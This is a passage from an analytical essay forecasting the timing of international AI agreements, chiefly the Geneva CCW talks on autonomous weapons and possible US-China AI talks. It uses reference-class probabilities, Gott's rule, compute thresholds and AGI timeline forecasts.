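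They also warned that the rule gives poor guidance when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the observation period has been short. In November 2015, when the autonomous weapons talks were two years old, Gott's rule gave them an even chance of ending by late 2017. The rule is also very sensitive to the start date. Counted from the refusal of December 2021, the talks are 4.9 years old, and the rule gives them a 29 percent chance of ending within two years. Counted from the new mandate of 21 November 2026, they are two weeks old, and the rule gives them a 98 percent chance of ending by the end of 2028.

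### Six percent or fifty-eight?

The chance of a result in the autonomous weapons talks within two years depends mostly on which past cases a forecaster uses.

| Basis for the forecast | Chance of an ending within two years | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Trade agreements, one every 28 months | 58% | The talks resemble trade negotiations that succeeded |
| Guest's average, one agreement every 4.5 years | 36% | The talks resemble treaties that governments concluded |
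| Gott's rule, from November 2013 | 13% | Only the age of the talks is informative |
| Five agreements in 83 years of talks | 11% | The eight cases are typical and the hazard is constant |
| The nine stalled treaty talks | 6% | The talks resemble famous deadlocks |

The last figure comes from the nine stalls described earlier. They lasted 90 years in total and three of them ended, a rate of 0.03 endings a year. Adding the two short stalls that people tend to leave out of such lists raises the chance to about 10 percent.

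The CCW talks are treaty talks, arms control talks, talks under a consensus rule and talks that two great powers oppose, and each description leads to a different probability. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that it arises in some form for other accounts of probability besides those that define it as a frequency, including those that treat it as a degree of belief. He notes that people usually regard the problem as a difficulty, often a fatal one, for the frequency accounts.

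AI's novelty should make forecasters less certain, but it doesn't make a quick agreement more likely. A common objection is that AI is too unusual for any past negotiation to serve as a guide. But someone who rejects all the reference classes still needs some basis for a forecast, and a hunch about the Geneva talks also rests on a view of which features of the situation matter. The objection is weaker for autonomous weapons than for frontier AI, because governments have negotiated limits on new weapons many times but have never negotiated a cap on a commercial technology that a few companies are racing to improve.

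The age of the talks helps show which classes fit better. If the CCW talks had had Guest's average rate since 2013, their chance of lasting 13 years would have been only 6 percent. At the lower rate, with the CCW itself left out of the calculation, the chance was about 40 percent. A forecaster who trusted both rates equally in 2013 should now give Guest's rate about 12 percent of the weight, which makes the combined two-year forecast about 16 percent. Guest did not intend the average for talks like these, and used it only as a starting point for forecasting talks that would eventually succeed.

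These figures also don't all refer to the same event. Gott's rule and the nine stalls count every kind of ending, including abandonment. Almost half of the trade negotiations in Konken's data failed, so if the CCW talks end within two years, they could easily end without a treaty. A 13 percent chance of an ending might therefore mean a 7 to 9 percent chance of a binding text.

### What the vetoes change in Geneva

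The number of parties should have little effect on the forecast. The formula from regional trade deals overstates how much large groups slow talks, and most of the CCW's 128 parties want similar things. It matters more that two of the objecting parties are determined and can each stop a protocol. Løvold concluded that the November mandate lets either Russia or the United States veto any future move towards binding rules.

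Russia's position also appears to be stable. Jurist reports that during the conference Russia cited a paper it submitted to the expert group in 2024, which argued that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests. Few negotiations in the reference classes involved a major military power that held a veto, objected to the purpose of the agreement and was comfortable waiting. The closest cases, the biological weapons protocol and the fissile material ban, have still not produced a treaty.

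The new mandate, however, suggests a higher chance of success, since the parties have never before agreed to draft a text on autonomous weapons by a fixed date. Almost all of that chance falls at the end of 2028, when the group is due to recommend a legal form, rather than being spread evenly over the two years as a constant hazard assumes. The US presidential election that November will come too late to change the US delegation's instructions, because a new president takes office only in January 2029.

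The chance of a binding CCW protocol by the end of 2028 is probably below the 11 to 13 percent estimated from the records, though the evidence isn't precise enough to separate one in ten from one in twenty. A nonbinding text is much more likely, with perhaps an even chance, because the United States has said it would accept one and the expert group has adopted documents by consensus before. Another extension of the mandate would also be normal for this forum.

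Over longer periods the chance rises slowly. By late 2031, around the time of the next review conference, a constant hazard of 0.06 gives 26 percent and Gott's rule gives 28 percent. By 2036 they give 45 and 43 percent. The two estimates differ clearly only much later, because Gott's rule allows for more talks that never end. Thirty years from now, 84 percent of such talks would have ended under the constant hazard, against 70 percent under Gott's rule.

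These figures don't cover treaties that supporters negotiate elsewhere. The processes on mines, cluster munitions and nuclear weapons each took less than a year and a half, so a group of willing states that took the talks outside the CCW in 2027 could have a binding treaty before the expert group finishes. The chance of that depends less on how long talks take than on whether enough governments decide to leave.

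### Why talks between Washington and Beijing are harder to date

The United States and China have not said that they are negotiating a text on AI, so there is no start date from which to forecast. If we count from their first official meeting on AI in May 2024, Gott's rule would give a 44 percent chance that the channel ends within two years. But Sevilla and Erdil warned about cases like this, where the observation period is short and there are strong reasons to expect a long wait. The channel's end might also mean only that the officials stopped meeting.

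In the trade data, two-party deals concluded at 2.8 times the rate of the others. But in Guest's table, the nuclear agreements between Washington and Moscow took 3.4 years on average, slightly longer than multilateral agreements in general. Having only two parties apparently doesn't save time when they are rival powers negotiating about their strongest weapons. Neither can put pressure on the other by threatening to go ahead without it, because a two-party agreement needs both.

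Guest doubted that the talks would have only two sides, because China would probably not want limits that left out American allies capable of building advanced AI, such as Britain. Guest therefore thought it about 50 percent likely that the easiest route has two steps, an informal agreement between the United States and its allies followed by one with China. Guest gave a direct deal between the United States and China about a 30 percent chance of being the easiest route, and it would be easier if the allies proved hard to coordinate. The two-step route adds a negotiation before the main one, and each step can fail.

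Looser forms of cooperation have better odds. *Informal Diplomacy for Global AI Safety* (2026), a report from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, finds that near-term cooperation is most feasible on reporting incidents, classifying risks in a shared way and helping countries build expertise. None of these requires governments to share sensitive technical details or access to computing power. On the public forecasting site Metaculus, 86 forecasters answering the question *Before 2029, will a new international organization focused on AI safety* gave a 35 percent chance that such a body would be set up with at least three members of the G7, a group of rich democracies. They thought this more likely not to happen, even though the body would not need to include China or the United States or have binding rules.

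### Could fear make governments hurry?

Past negotiators were rarely afraid that the subject of their talks might kill everyone, and Guest expected that fear to be the main reason for AI talks to go faster than average. After Chernobyl, governments agreed on two undemanding conventions in five months, but the harder rules on reactor safety took eight years.

Even if fear tripled the hazard from 0.06 to 0.18 a year, the chance of agreement within two years would rise only from 11 to 30 percent. Guest's own adjustment was much smaller and shortened the average wait by only half a year. One reason was that worried governments might hold off on a treaty while they learned which safety measures work, because a treaty that required the wrong ones would be hard to change.

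One government can also become afraid before the other. Guest thought this would matter less than it seems. A visible accident would alarm both countries, and if one was much more worried, it could offer the other something in return for joining. An accident that makes AI look powerful could also persuade a government that it must not fall behind, and so make it less interested in limits.

### Texts that go out of date

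Many proposed agreements on frontier AI would regulate systems trained with more than a fixed amount of computing. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews these proposals, whose suggested thresholds range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations, a ten-thousandfold difference. As algorithms improve, developers can train an equally capable system with less computing, so a fixed threshold gradually stops covering the systems it was meant to regulate.

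Suppose better algorithms halve the computing needed each year. The requirement would fall sixteenfold during a four-year negotiation. A limit that delegates drafted at 10^25 would be out of date by the time they signed, because it would then have to be about 6 × 10^23 to have the same effect.

Drafters can deal with this by separating the commitment from the numerical threshold. One proposal in the review would have members meet at least once a year to revise the threshold, and two researchers it cites suggest doing so as often as every couple of months. The EU's AI Act already leaves such updates to an office of the European Commission. A framework convention does something similar on a larger scale, with governments agreeing on general duties first and adding detailed protocols later. Supporters of this approach recommend listing the planned protocols in the original text, with a timetable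 for negotiating them.

Both solutions create new problems for a forecaster. If revising the threshold needs consensus, any member can veto each revision, and updates could stall soon after the treaty is signed. If a technical body can revise it alone, governments are agreeing to limits they cannot foresee, which should make them bargain longer over who sits on that body. A framework convention can be quick to sign, but its first protocol requires a separate negotiation, whose length also has to be forecast. The CCW has not added a protocol since 2003.

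Rules on autonomous weapons are less likely to be outdated by fast technological change. A rule about whether a person must approve each target applies equally to today's simple systems and to much better ones. However, the number of countries that own the weapons and want to keep them does change quickly.

### When companies matter as much as governments

Companies build nearly all frontier AI, but only governments can join a treaty. The records of past negotiations therefore leave out companies, whose cooperation an AI agreement would need. Nuclear arms control did not really have this problem, because the governments negotiating it owned the missiles.

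Some proposals would use the market to bring companies in. Scholefield and colleagues describe a proposal by Trager and others for an international organisation that would certify whether each state holds its AI developers to common standards. Certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. Existing standards bodies already influence regulation without a treaty. Companies know their own systems best, but they have an interest in not finding problems, so researchers recommend that outsiders run the safety tests.

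A forecast about treaties therefore doesn't apply to safety practices, which could become common among the leading companies much sooner. But a company can abandon a voluntary commitment whenever a competitor gets ahead, and its government may not object. Company commitments also do nothing about autonomous weapons, whose customers are armed forces.

Some researchers in the same review think binding agreements and new institutions are infeasible in the near future. They point to competition between the great powers, the different approaches of the United States, China and the EU, and the time it takes to negotiate and ratify agreements. They would rather strengthen the existing network of summits, standards bodies and safety institutes, and they expect progress to come first as declarations and norms. The records mostly support them on timing. The records are less convincing as a reason not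 to start negotiating, because governments that wait for better conditions will still have years of bargaining ahead of them.

### Set against forecasts of AI progress

Some of the people building AI expect it to advance much faster than treaties do. Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, within two to three years (The Free Press Journal, *'It's Soon'*, October 2026). His co-founder Shane Legg gives a 65 percent chance that what he calls "Minimal AGI" will exist before 2028 (Digg, *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot*, November 2026).

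By Guest's numbers, if both governments became seriously alarmed today, they would have a 2 percent chance of signing an agreement within two years and a 10 percent chance within three. The chance of signing one in the 13 months left before 2028 would be far below 1 percent. On these forecasts, an agreement that limits training would almost certainly come after the systems it was meant to prevent.

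AGI may arrive earlier or later than Hassabis and Legg expect. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord argues that there is too little evidence to know when AI will transform the world, and that sensible plans should allow for a wide range of dates. A treaty that takes until the mid-2030s would be useless if the change comes early but valuable if it comes late. Governments that start negotiating only once they are sure AGI is near will be late in either case.

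Any CCW rules on autonomous weapons would still be useful after AGI exists, perhaps more so, since AGI would make such weapons cheaper and more capable. But if Hassabis is right, much better systems will become available just as the expert group is choosing between a binding and a nonbinding text in late 2028. By then, states that doubted the need for new rules may have stronger military reasons to refuse them.

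Preparation can shorten the wait. In 2023, Guest's main recommendation was to develop and test ways to monitor how much computing power AI developers use, because no limit on training would work without them and governments would otherwise have to invent them during the talks. This work would be useful even if the AGI forecasts are wrong by a decade.
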